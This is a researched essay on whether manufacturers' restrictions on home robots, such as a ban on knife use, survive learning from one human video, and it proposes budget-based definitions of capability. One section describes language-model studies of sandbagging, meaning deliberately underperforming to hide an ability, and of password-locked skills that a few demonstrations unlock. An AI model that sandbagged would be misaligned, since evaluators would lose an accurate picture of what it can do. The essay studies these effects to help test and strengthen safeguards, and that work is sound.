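# Whether limits on a robot's abilities hold when it can learn by watching people

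## How robots learn skills and how makers limit them

A general-purpose robot is sold to do many different chores instead of one. It learns most of its movements from recorded examples, because nobody can program by hand every motion that clearing a table might need. Makers also want to prevent robots from doing some tasks. For example, a company may want a home robot to fold towels but not to handle a blade near a child. For a long time this was easy to arrange, since a robot could do only what its maker had taught it. Robots have now begun to learn new tasks after the sale, in some cases from one video of a person doing the task, so a robot could learn a skill from its owner that its maker had withheld.

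### From an instruction to a movement

When the owner of a kitchen robot with two arms and a pair of cameras tells it to put a mug in the dishwasher, a learned program called the robot policy turns what the robot senses and hears into movements. In many new robots, the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which builds on a model trained on images and text. It takes in camera images and an instruction, and outputs actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to VLAs and defences against them, describes three parts that modern VLAs share.

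A visual encoder first divides the camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The encoder has usually trained on huge collections of captioned pictures, so the numbers for a patch showing a mug correspond fairly well to the word "mug". A large language model, the same kind of program that runs a chatbot, then processes these numbers together with the owner's words and, in many systems, the current positions of the robot's joints. An action decoder turns the result into commands for the arm, such as how far to move left or down and when to close the gripper. Some decoders produce a short series of movements at once. The arm carries them out, the cameras take a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the mug is in the rack.

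Li and colleagues write the policy as a probability distribution, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$, which gives the probability of each action $a_t$ at moment $t$, given everything the robot has observed so far ($o_{\le t}$) and the instruction ($l$). Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers in the model that are set during training and normally stay fixed in use. OpenVLA, a widely known open model, has seven billion weights. The robot can load a dishwasher because its weights make the right movements probable when the image contains a dishwasher and the instruction is about dishes. The model has no list of tasks, so a maker cannot remove one skill by deleting an entry.

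Training sets the weights in stages. The encoder and the language model first train on pictures and text from the internet, so the model has very probably processed many photographs of bread knives before anyone connects it to an arm. Engineers then train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a robot doing a task, used to teach that task. At this stage the recordings mostly show robots, often steered by a person by remote control, because these recordings include the commands that moved the arm as well as the pictures. Training adjusts the weights until the model is likely to produce the recorded action in the recorded situation. One large collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million of these demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot body.

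### Two places to keep a lesson

Suppose a robot's owner buys a new dishwasher with an odd rack, and the robot keeps putting mugs where the plates should go. The maker could fix this by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. An operator would steer a robot through the job dozens of times, and the maker would train the model on the recordings, which would change its weights. Or the owner could use in-context learning, by filming herself placing one mug and giving the robot the video. The video becomes part of the context, which is everything the model receives while it runs, including instructions, camera images and demonstration videos. The model's weights stay the same, but the robot moves differently because the model's input has changed.

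Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a review that draws on 412 publications, use symbols to show how fine-tuning differs from in-context learning. Fine-tuning replaces the model's weights, $\theta$, with new weights, $\theta_{\text{task}}$. In-context learning keeps $\theta$ and makes the action also depend on the context, $C_t$. Both draw on perception and movement that the model already has. Their example is a packing robot that can grasp every part but needs a demonstration to show it the packing order. The mug video works in the same way, since the robot could already pick up a mug. A video would have to provide much more information to teach the robot a movement it has never made.

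Experiments show that a video in the context can improve a robot's performance, though some of the experiments are very small. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model on controlling a robot to pick up a red towel or a notebook. The robot succeeded in two of three attempts with each object when the model also received a human video, and in none of three without it. But *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which a single demonstration brought no overall gain when a language model acted directly as the policy.

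How long a lesson lasts and how it can be removed depend on where it is stored. Clearing the context removes the mug video, while undoing fine-tuning requires restoring the old weights. A robot can also have a demonstration memory, a store of videos from which it retrieves the one that fits its current task. Huang and colleagues point out that an external memory can persist without any training. The mug lesson can therefore survive a restart and last for months while the weights remain exactly as the maker shipped them, so comparing them with the factory copy would not reveal the lesson.

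The common phrase "one-shot learning" means only that one demonstration was enough for the robot to learn. Some one-shot methods put the demonstration in the model's context, while others use it to change the model's weights.

### Learning by watching

The idea of teaching a robot by letting it watch is over thirty years old. In *Learning by watching*, Kuniyoshi, Inaba and Inoue (1994) presented a system that watched a person assemble blocks. It split the task into separate operations as they happened, identified each one, and worked out which ones depended on others. It then produced a symbolic plan that the robot could carry out in a different workspace, with the blocks starting in different positions.

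Learned policies made the problem harder in one respect, because a video of a person contains no robot commands to copy. Yu and Finn (2018), in *One-shot imitation from watching videos*, add that a human arm looks nothing like a robot's, and that tracing the path of the hand is not enough, since the task depends on what the motion does to the objects. Their method first trained a policy on a few thousand demonstrations in which people and robots did the same tasks. One human video and a small change to the weights then let the robot repeat the task with an object it had never handled. Yu, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning*, measured success rates of 93.8% for placing an object, 88.9% for pushing one and 80.0% for picking one up and putting it in a container. These tests used new objects but familiar movements, and the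 researchers stated that they had not yet shown a robot learning entirely new motions this way. Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, describe how researchers have since turned to first-person video from wearable cameras to train robots. *HOST* (2026) reports a system that acquires new skills from one human video in 29 seconds on average, with a 62% average success rate.

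### Four ways to limit a robot

A restriction is any measure a maker takes to keep a robot from doing a given task. For example, the maker of a kitchen robot might want it to load the dishwasher but never cut anything with a knife.

The cheapest way to limit a robot is to leave the skill out of its training. The maker collects thousands of demonstrations of handling dishes and none of slicing bread. Many robots probably have most of their limits by accident, because nobody recorded the data. But this method leaves out less than it seems to. The internet pictures and text from the first stage of training still include knives and bread. And a robot that loads a dishwasher has to pick up dirty knives, so it learns to find the handle, grip it and carry the knife across the kitchen. The training leaves out only the sawing motion and handling the loaf.

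A maker can also remove or suppress a skill, such as cutting, after training. This matters most to a company that starts from somebody else's model, which may have been trained on demonstrations of cutting. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen behaviour or piece of knowledge. A milder variant trains the model to decline when the owner asks for sliced bread, but it is unclear how much of the ability remains.

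Gating works from outside the policy and leaves it unchanged. A skill gate restricts which skills anyone may install or run on the robot. The kitchen robot, for example, might start only chores on a list signed by the maker. A safety filter is a separate controller that changes or blocks a movement that would break a stated physical limit, such as keeping a gripper that holds a knife at least half a metre from any person. Because this filter only limits movements, it would still permit slicing in an empty kitchen.

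Finally, the maker can limit the robot's body with weak motors, low speed or soft fingers. A robot cannot make its motors stronger by watching videos. But these limits also hinder permitted chores. Fingers too soft to hold a bread knife steady will have trouble with a wet frying pan.

Li and colleagues group defences for VLAs by when they act. Unlearning is applied during training, while guardrails on decisions, monitoring and physical fail-safes operate while the robot is running. The survey presents these as defences against attacks, in which someone corrupts the training data or deceives the running robot with a doctored image or a misleading instruction. A person who makes breakfast in front of a robot is not attacking it, so a defence that looks for signs of an attack may find none.

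### Two robots on the market

NEO, a home robot from the Californian company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and Merritt (2026) lists unloading the dishwasher among its chores. It comes with a limit close to the one in the example. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* paraphrases 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as telling the Wall Street Journal that the robot "can't pick up overly heavy items, hot things, or sharp things".

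It is not clear what kind of restriction "can't" refers to here. The weight limit is physical, since 1X's *NEO* page lists a payload of 18 pounds for each arm. But a bread knife weighs a few ounces, and hands meant to put away dishes could presumably grip one. So the limit on sharp things, which the product page does not mention, probably comes from the training data, software or company policy.

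On the same page, 1X promises that "with continued use, NEO learns and unlocks new capabilities". Owners can book a remote 1X employee to guide the robot through a chore it has not learned, which helps it learn the chore. A few fixed limits are compatible with continued learning, but they have to hold as the robot's abilities change.

At least one other company is advertising the knife work that 1X rules out. According to ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026), DYNA Robotics of Redwood City, California, is previewing a workplace robot that the company says can load washers, fold towels and chop vegetables without human assistance. DYNA says its technology is already used in restaurants, among other places, though that doesn't establish that it chops food there. A ban on knife work in a home robot therefore reflects one maker's decision about one product rather than a general inability of robots.

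### The bread knife

The kitchen robot is allowed to load the dishwasher but not to cut with a knife. Every morning, while it puts away last night's plates, its owner slices bread on the counter in front of the cameras, without meaning to teach it anything. After a year the robot has seen this more than three hundred times, with the same knife and from much the same angle. Yu and Finn cite earlier work in which a policy that worked from raw images needed 200 demonstrations to learn to reach for a single fixed object. Those demonstrations came from an expert performing the skill to train the policy, whereas the breakfast footage contains no commands for the robot's arm. But there is a lot of footage, and it shows the exact kitchen in which the robot would have to do the cutting.

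A robot could learn from the footage in two ways. If the robot keeps a demonstration memory, the owner might later say "do the bread the way I do it", and the robot might retrieve a clip and follow it. Or the footage could go back to the maker and become training data for the next version of the model. The second route is an ordinary part of the business. Road to VR quotes Børnich as saying of NEO, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." This route could also spread the skill to robots in kitchens where nobody slices bread.

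Neither route is certain to work. Someone or something has to pick out the right clip and treat it as a task to perform, and a robot may follow the general steps of slicing but fail to hold the loaf steady. The question is whether the maker's restriction prevents the robot from cutting or the robot has just not learned to cut yet. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by withholding a skill from a robot, showing it the skill and measuring what it could do afterwards. The evidence therefore has to come from experiments in teaching robots new skills and from attempts to remove abilities from trained models, many of which are language models with no body.

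## What it means to say that a robot cannot do something

Suppose a kitchen robot's owner asks it twenty times to slice a loaf of bread, and it never does. She has learned only that it did not cut bread when it got a spoken instruction and nothing else. She has not shown it a video, and nobody has trained it further. Either could happen later, so a useful definition of "cannot" has to specify what people may do to the robot before it tries again.

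### Capability within a budget

A robot's capability at a task, within a budget $B$, is the highest success rate that any permitted input or training within that budget can produce:

$$C_B(R,T) = \max_{u \in U(B)} P(R \text{ succeeds at } T \mid u)$$

Here $R$ is the robot, $T$ is the task, and $U(B)$ is everything that people with a given kind of access could do to the robot using at most $B$ in resources, including demonstrations, computing and human time. "Permitted" refers to the access. An owner who can only talk to the robot and show it videos has fewer options than an engineer who can change its weights, even if both have a whole weekend. Steering the arms by remote control does not count, because then a person is doing the cutting.

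A larger budget includes everything a smaller one does, so capability can only rise or stay the same as $B$ grows. Because capability is defined as a maximum, a test gives only a lower bound on it. If one shaky video gets the robot to 10%, a better video might get it to 40%. Elicitation is the search for that maximum.

The definition uses a success rate because almost any behaviour has some chance of happening. An arm that moved at random would eventually cut a slice of bread. Li and Liu (2026) make the same point about language models in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, since these models give at least a tiny probability to nearly every sequence of words. They therefore define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with limited sampling, searching and training.

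*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which also concerns language models, counts a model as incapable of a task if its chance of success is below about 2.3%, and as capable if it can solve the task reliably with a finite amount of computing. Results between the two are erratic. Even at a 2.3% chance of success, 128 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Someone who wants one correct proof can keep the successful attempt and delete the others, but nobody can undo a robot's failed attempts to use a bread knife.

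### The kitchen robot at four budgets

The table applies the definition to slicing bread. Its success rates are invented, to show how one robot can have four different capabilities on the same day.

| Budget | What people do | Imagined success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction | The owner says "slice the bread" | 0% |
| One demonstration in context | The owner films herself cutting a slice and gives the robot the video | 15% |
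| Fifty demonstrations with fine-tuning | An operator steers the robot through the job fifty times, and an engineer trains the model on the recordings | 80% |
| Unlimited training | A laboratory collects as much data as it wants and trains for as long as it likes | 97% |

"This robot cannot slice bread" is true in the sense given in the table's first row and false in the sense given in the third, which involves fine-tuning. If the maker keeps the model's weights to itself, only the maker can fine-tune them, but anybody with a suitable computer can fine-tune an open model.

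The second row is the hardest to guess, because published success rates for learning from one video vary widely by task. Success also depends on what the robot has learned before, and this one can already carry a knife. In the last row, only physical limits remain.

### Four explanations for one failure

The owner's twenty failed requests have at least four possible explanations.

The skill may be absent, meaning the weights hold too little of what slicing requires and only a large amount of new training would supply it. It may be latent, meaning the robot has most of what it needs and a small amount of demonstration, such as one video, would bring the skill out. It may be suppressed, if the maker started from a model that could slice and then trained it to decline or to do the job badly. Or it may be unpermitted, meaning the policy can slice but a skill gate blocks the chore because it is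 not on the approved list.

A score from the finished robot will not show which of these explanations is correct. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) tested models that match pictures with text repeatedly during training, instead of only at the end. One test asked a model to match photographs of birds with descriptions that left out the birds' names. In a run that trained only on names, the score for kinds of bird outside the training set rose from about 13.9% to more than 15%. The gain had almost vanished in the version that the usual selection rule would have picked for release, so testing only that version would have missed the improvement. When the researchers examined one such decline, they found that the model's representation of the pictures still separated the kinds of bird well, but the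 connection to the descriptions had weakened. The study involved no robots, but many VLAs use visual encoders of this general type.

Capability also differs from tendency, which is how often the robot does something in ordinary use. A robot might slice bread well on request but never do it unprompted, or it might often try to slice bread and do it badly. Training a robot to refuse lowers its tendency to cut, but if one video is enough to overcome the refusal, its capability at a budget of one video was high all along. Watching people make breakfast every day could change either quantity. The robot might learn the sawing motion, or it might already know the motion and learn that this household expects sliced bread every morning.

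### Skills that came back

The best evidence on suppressed skills comes from language models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not, so they knew which skills were hidden. Without the password, a model that could write working programs mostly wrote bad ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

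For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects, took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest the difference arises because a full written answer carries more information than one letter and is harder to memorise.

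Training a model on 512 problems from one branch of mathematics also restored its performance in the other branches. This often worked across subjects too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. But demonstrations from a subject they had never locked did little to unlock the locked ones. Nobody knows yet whether robots behave similarly. If they do, a lesson in one suppressed skill could bring back others, whereas more practice at permitted chores might not.

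Training on demonstrations from a mediocre model left performance below the level the password would have unlocked. When the researchers used no demonstrations and only rewarded correct answers, they recovered most of the programming skill. They made much less progress in mathematics when the model's starting behaviour was weak and almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

The researchers also tested whether the lock was easy to undo only because they had added it to a finished model. They used very small models, of 18 million weights, that learned to apply simple functions to short lists of numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the amounts were still small. A robot maker who buys somebody else's model and suppresses cutting afterwards is using the kind of lock that is easier to undo.

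A later study of larger models got less uniform results. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, examined "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave models a reason to answer wrongly, then tried to recover the real ability from four correct demonstrations, averaging over five trials. On MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, Mistral-24B scored about 24% while sandbagging. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 68%, and the researchers' own method, which adjusts only a small part of the model, raised it to 71%. Qwen3-32B rose from 27% to 64% with ordinary fine-tuning, but its results varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

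The researchers also tried putting five correct examples in the context instead. Qwen3-32B jumped to 73%, while Mistral-24B got worse and fell to 16%.

The pattern reversed in two versions of Mistral that had a password lock in their weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on four demonstrations got them only to 28% and 18%, while five examples in the context got them to 58% and 51% without any training. An evaluator who had tried only the fine-tuning would have badly underestimated both models. This is why the budget definition takes the maximum over every available method, and why a failed attempt to bring out a skill is weak evidence that the skill is missing.

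Both studies tested abilities that the researchers had good reason to think the model already had, so we can learn a lot from them about suppressed abilities but very little about absent ones. They also measured written answers. A language model that recovers a skill needs only to produce the right text, whereas a robot must also hold the loaf while cutting it. The experiments do give a reason to distrust a robot whose only safeguard is that its maker trained it to be bad at cutting, though how well removing an ability prevents relearning is a larger question.

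### Teaching and eliciting

The owner's video might show the robot which of its existing movements she wants when she says "do the bread", which is eliciting, or it might supply a movement the robot never had, which is teaching. The success rate could rise by the same amount in both cases.

Li and Liu explain the difference with a formula for training that rewards good responses while keeping the model close to its original behaviour:

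$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The original model gives response $y$ in situation $x$ with probability $p_0$, and the trained model gives it with probability $q$. $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This kind of training multiplies existing probabilities. Suppose that before training, when the robot hears "do the bread", it puts the loaf away 1,000 times as often as it saws. Sawing becomes the more likely response once its reward exceeds the reward for putting the loaf away by more than $\beta \ln 1{,}000$, or about $6.9\beta$. A very rare behaviour can therefore become the usual one quite suddenly. But if sawing starts with a probability of zero, no reward will raise that probability.

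To test whether a behaviour is merely rare, researchers can give the original model many more attempts and see if it appears. Li and Liu also describe tasks behind a "barrier", where success requires a series of unlikely steps and more attempts barely help. Slicing bread may be one such task, because the robot has to steady the loaf, set the blade, saw without crushing the crumb and stop at the board, and a mistake at any step spoils the slice. Getting past a barrier requires changing how the model produces its attempts, for example with a search procedure, a tool or new information. A video of a person slicing bread adds information about the order of the steps, but little about how hard to press.

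Li and Liu's argument is theoretical, and it gives no number for how much a model has learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose one. Their measure counts surprise in bits. If a model gave the correct answer a probability of one half, the answer costs one bit, and if it gave a probability of one sixteenth, the answer costs four. The procedure takes the training examples one at a time and records the cost of each answer before the model trains on it. It then subtracts what the fully trained model would pay, on average, for the same number of new examples:

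$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

The first term is the model's loss on answer $y_i$ to input $x_i$, using the weights from just before it trained on that example. The second is the average loss on a new example under the final weights, $\theta^*$. The total, Excess Description Length, estimates how much generally useful information the model learned from the examples.

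A made-up case with ten examples shows how this works. In the first model, the loss is 4 bits on the first example and 0.5 bits on each of the other nine, and the final loss on new examples is also 0.5 bits. The excess over that final loss is 3.5 bits, all from the first example. In the second model, the loss is 4 bits on each of the first five examples and 2 bits on each of the next five. Several more passes through the same data then bring the loss on new examples down to 0.5 bits, so the excess is 25 bits. Both models start and finish with the same loss, but the second had far more to learn.

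Donoway and colleagues expect eliciting and teaching to look different as the training set grows. In eliciting, the excess per example falls steadily, because later examples repeat what the first one settled. In the made-up case, ten more examples would halve it. In teaching, the excess may rise for a while, because early examples help fully only once the model has seen enough of the others. If a robot had to handle ten equally common kinds of loaf, each differently, it would need about 29 random demonstrations, on average, to see every kind.

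The same framework explains how one example can have a large effect. If a robot already has eight equally plausible routines for a loaf, a video that fits only one of them removes all three bits of uncertainty about which to use, without teaching the robot a new routine.

Donoway and colleagues also preview experiments on language models with one to fourteen billion weights. When they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, the information needed for the target task fell by a factor of roughly ten to a hundred, and training on that task went from looking like teaching to looking like eliciting. This suggests that each permitted chore that has something in common with slicing, such as carrying knives or scrubbing a pan while holding it still, could reduce the information the kitchen robot needs to acquire slicing.

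Nobody appears to have measured Excess Description Length for a robot learning a forbidden skill, and the measure would have limits there. It depends on the training method as well as on the model and the data. The framework covers fine-tuning on examples with known answers, so it does not directly apply to learning from a video in the model's context. It also measures only prediction, and a policy might predict a demonstrator's next movement very well and still let the loaf slip, because small errors add up over a long task.

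### Three awkward robots

Philosophers have long held that a person can do something if she would succeed at it by trying. This idea is useful for robots even if they have no wishes. A robot can count as trying to slice bread when the best explanation of its movements is that it is aiming to do so. An experimenter can check this by changing the scene. The sawing should move if she shifts the loaf ten centimetres to the left, but stay the same if she changes the tablecloth. A robot that repeats one fixed motion cuts the bread only by luck, because the loaf happens to be under the blade.

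The first awkward robot has never sliced anything but would do it well after seeing one video. In everyday speech, somebody who could learn chess this afternoon can't yet play chess, and in that sense this robot can't slice. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is unreasonable if it effectively provides the capability. For example, a prompt may ask a model to translate like a professional but may not supply a French–English dictionary. It is hard to say whether a slicing video is more like the request or the dictionary, because that depends on how much of the movement the robot already has. The distinction matters less for a maker's promise, because the robot ends up slicing bread in either case. The budget definition covers both cases and includes the resources each one required.

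The second robot tries to slice but makes a clean cut in only 4 of 100 attempts, so its capability at slicing is 4%. In many of the other attempts, the knife skids across the counter. Slicing is the wrong task to measure here, because the maker wanted to keep a moving blade away from people, and this robot is fully capable of moving a blade. The task in the definition has to be the event that the restriction is meant to prevent, which for dangerous tools usually includes the attempt. A little learning may even make things worse, since the robot in the second row of the table has learned enough to start cutting but fails 85% of the time.

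The third robot has strong motors and firm fingers, but nobody has taught it to use a knife. Its hardware shows only that its body would not prevent it from slicing if the budget were unlimited. How close it is to slicing now depends on its training, and an engineer could find out only by trying to elicit the skill with increasing budgets. Without that test, a maker knows only that the robot hasn't cut anything, which is roughly what the owner knew on the first day.

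### "With enough training, any robot can"

A sceptic could object that the definition fails in the bottom row of the table, where training is unlimited. Every robot can then do whatever its body allows, so "cannot" applies only to physical limits such as weak motors and soft fingers. The sceptic could add that if the training budget is adjustable, a maker can always pick one small enough to make the robot look safe.

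The first half of this is correct, and it is a good reason to always state a capability with a budget. Li and Liu accept the same consequence for language models. Some behaviours are out of reach for a given model with a given budget and training process, but "Unsupported does not mean impossible forever." The answer to the second half is to fix the budget $B$ at what the robot will have in deployment, rather than let its maker choose a convenient one.

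For the kitchen robot, the budget includes years of instructions and any video the owner makes. It also includes the three hundred breakfasts a year made in front of the cameras, if the robot stores them or the maker trains on them, and remote lessons where a company offers them, as 1X does for NEO. It excludes a laboratory with thousands of loaves and access to the weights, unless the weights are public, in which case outside laboratories count too.

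The figure should reflect what the most determined user can get the robot to do. If a company sells a hundred thousand robots, a few owners will probably spend a weekend trying to get theirs to cook, and an average over all households would hide their results.

$B$ is still hard to estimate when it is fixed in this way. A software update could make the robot much better at learning from video, which would raise its capability at slicing even though nobody had taught it anything about knives. A budget estimated at the factory can therefore be out of date within a year. But a stated budget gives outsiders something more specific to check and dispute than a bare claim that the robot cannot cut. They can point out, for example, that the budget leaves out remote lessons or assumes that owners will never film themselves.

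### A restriction that survives deployment

A restriction survives deployment if, while it is in place, nothing that people can do within the deployment budget raises the chance of the forbidden event above a stated limit:

$$\max_{u \in U(B_{\text{dep}})} P(E \mid R^{+}, u) \le \varepsilon$$

$E$ is the event the maker wants to prevent, such as the robot pressing a blade against anything. $B_{\text{dep}}$ is the budget available in deployment, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable chance of $E$ in any one attempt. $R^{+}$ is the complete robot, including its body, learned policy, skill gate and safety filter. $U(B_{\text{dep}})$ includes any way of disabling the gate that owners could realistically find.

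The more harm an action could do, the smaller $\varepsilon$ has to be. If $\varepsilon$ were 2.3%, the threshold for incapability in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a robot that counts as unable to slice bread could still do it about eight times a year if its owner asked every morning. That rate might be acceptable for folding towels that should have been left alone, but not for picking up a knife near a child. However, a smaller $\varepsilon$ takes many more test trials to confirm.

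Because the definition covers the complete robot, a restriction can hold even after the policy has learned the skill. If the kitchen robot learns to slice by watching its owner make breakfast, the restriction still holds as long as the gate reliably keeps the robot from starting to slice. But a restriction has failed if the maker merely left slicing out of the training data and one good video is enough to get the robot slicing, even though it passed every test at the factory.

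## Learning a task from one video without changing the model

*HOST* comes close to testing whether one video can give a robot a skill that its maker left out of training. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, Tsinghua University and the company X Square Robot presented the system in July 2026. The robot has two arms with two-fingered grippers, and three cameras. A person films a task once, and the robot attempts it by in-context learning.

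### From a person's hands to a robot's grippers

The policy takes a video as well as the usual camera images and instruction:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid \tau^d, \ell, o^r_{t-K:t}, s^r_t)$$

As in the formula for a VLA, $a_t$ is the action, $\ell$ is the instruction and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The demonstration video is $\tau^d$, $o^r_{t-K:t}$ stands for the robot's recent camera images, and $s^r_t$ is the current position of its arms and grippers.

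The model turns the human video into robot movements in three steps.

The model first estimates how far the robot has got through the demonstrated task, using a window of 192 frames instead of the whole video. If the window starts at frame 100 and the model estimates that the robot is three quarters of the way through it, the estimated position is frame 244, and the model centres the next window there.

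The model then predicts what the robot's own cameras will show if the task continues as it does in the video. For example, the owner's video might show her hand slicing a loaf, while the prediction shows a gripper doing the same on the robot's counter. The model can do this because the researchers built it from Wan2.2, a program that generates video.

Finally, the model computes which movements would lead from the current view to the predicted one. The robot carries out 32 small movements, then takes new pictures and estimates its progress again.

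### Why matching by the clock fails

To train such a model, the researchers needed pairs of recordings of the same task, and they had to know which moments in each pair matched. The obvious method is to match moments by how far through each recording they occur, so that the midpoint of one goes with the midpoint of the other.

But people and robots work at different speeds, and the difference varies within a task. Suppose the owner's 20-second video shows 5 seconds of steadying the loaf and 15 of sawing, while the robot takes 60 seconds and spends the first 40 getting hold of the loaf. Halfway through its attempt, the robot is still trying to grip the loaf, but the midpoint of the video shows the knife well into the crust. A model trained on many such mismatched pairs gets little help from the video and learns to rely on other inputs.

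*HOST* matches the recordings by progress through the task. A separate alignment model turns each frame into a list of numbers and looks for the best pairing of frames that never runs backwards. Training also rewards the model when a frame matched to the other recording and back again ends up where it started. Nobody has to label any frames. Measured against moments that people had marked by hand, clock matching was off by about 7.9% of the task on average and progress matching by 0.6%.

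The alignment also determines what the policy trains to predict. A typical imitation method has the model predict the robot's movements over a fixed stretch of time. Here, the target depends on the video:

$$t_i = g(f(t) + i), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, 31$$

The function $f$ maps moment $t$ in the robot's recording to the matching video frame, and $g$ maps each of the video frames that follow back to a moment in the recording. If the next part of the video shows two strokes of the knife, the model trains on the part of the robot's recording that contains the same two strokes, however long they took.

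Both changes substantially improved success on new tasks. A model given the whole video at once succeeded in 21% of attempts. Giving it only a window of the video, chosen by elapsed time, raised this to 29%, and choosing the window by progress raised it to 45%. Tying the training targets to the video as well raised it to 62%. In a separate comparison that kept those targets, a model that predicted actions directly from the video succeeded in 34% of attempts. This rose to 43% with the progress estimate added, 55% when the model also predicted future images alongside its actions, and 62% when it derived the actions from those images.

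The owner's video contains the same information in all these versions, so a software update alone could nearly triple a robot's capability after one video. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* raises the same issue for robots controlled by a language model, which may make hundreds of decisions in one attempt. Their performance also depends on which part of the demonstration the model receives and when.

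The model learns to follow videos through training. The researchers first used 193,462 recordings of robots doing 229 tasks. They paired recordings of the same task, using one as the demonstration and the other as the movements to learn. They then added 5,847 videos of people, each paired with robot recordings of the same task. A model trained only on the human videos and their matching robot recordings did poorly, and success rose steadily as the researchers added more pairs of robot recordings. A maker could therefore improve a robot's ability to learn forbidden tasks from video while training it only on permitted ones.

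### One video against fifty demonstrations

The researchers tested the robot on 50 tasks that required skills missing from its training data, with 20 attempts at each. It had some success on every task. They also compared it with other methods on a subset of those tasks. The comparison gives real figures for several of the budgets that were hypothetical in the bread-slicing table.

| What the robot gets | Best average success rate | Time to prepare |
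|---|---|---|
| An instruction only | About 17% | None |
| One human video, with earlier methods | About 19% | One recording |
| One human video, with *HOST* | 62% | About 29 seconds |
| Fifty robot demonstrations and fine-tuning | 56% | At least 4 hours |

The rows come from different models, so they do not show one robot improving. The six-point lead over fine-tuning is modest, so it is safer to conclude that one video did about as well as fifty demonstrations. But fine-tuning took hours of collecting demonstrations and training, while the video took 29 seconds to record.

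This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether leaving a skill out of training stops a robot from learning it later. The researchers omitted these tasks to find out whether the robot could learn them, not to prevent it from doing so, but the training data would look the same if a maker had left out slicing for safety. The fact that a robot of this kind was never trained on a task is therefore weak assurance that it can't learn it. The tests do not show what would happen if a maker took further steps to prevent the learning, such as leaving out related skills or training the robot to decline.

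Changes in the surroundings made surprisingly little difference. The robot lost 1 percentage point under new lighting, 4 with unfamiliar objects and 6 in a different scene. It lost 9 when a person moved an object during the attempt. An owner would not need to closely match the conditions in her video.

Fine-tuning also made the robots worse at tasks they could already do. The researchers retested them on seven such tasks after teaching them a new one. After fine-tuning on fifty demonstrations of the new task, the best model kept only 43% of its earlier success on the old ones, and the other two kept 20% and 22%. *HOST*, which learns from a video, showed almost no change, as expected for a model whose weights stay fixed. If an owner fine-tuned her kitchen robot to slice bread, it might become noticeably worse at loading the dishwasher, which would discourage her and alert the maker. Teaching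 it from a video would not cause this decline, so it would remove both that deterrent and that warning.

### How far the result extends

Other recent systems support the idea that one video can be enough, though mostly with lower success rates. *Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design, with a model that predicts the robot's future images and then derives its actions. On seven simulated tasks left out of training, the model succeeded 47% of the time when given a human video, compared with 17% for the best rival, which received only text. To isolate the effect of the video, the researchers also trained two versions of the same starting model only on 43 other simulated tasks. On the new tasks, the version given text instructions succeeded 11% of the time, and the version given videos succeeded 36% of the time.

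The tests on a physical robot were less demanding in one respect, because the robot had already trained on 36 to 120 demonstrations of each general kind of task. It succeeded in 53% of attempts at putting objects into containers, 33% at moving three objects in the order shown, and 17% at inserting two table legs into the correct holes. The rival system's success rates were 43%, 10% and 0%.

Zhou and colleagues also describe how a robot can appear to learn from a video without doing so. During training, the robot's own recent images are often enough to predict what comes next, so the model can do well without using the human video. To counter this, they also made the model predict several later stages of the task. Huang and colleagues propose a general test, which is to change only the demonstration and see whether the robot's behaviour changes to match. Anyone checking whether a robot can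 learn a forbidden skill from video should run this test too, because a robot that ignored its video would appear safer than it is.

Zhou and colleagues trained the system on about 74,000 human–robot pairs in which software had generated the human video from a robot's recording. The videos that specified the simulated test tasks were also generated. This further complicates matters for makers, because an owner might be able to teach a robot to slice a loaf by generating a clip of hands doing it, without anybody performing the task.

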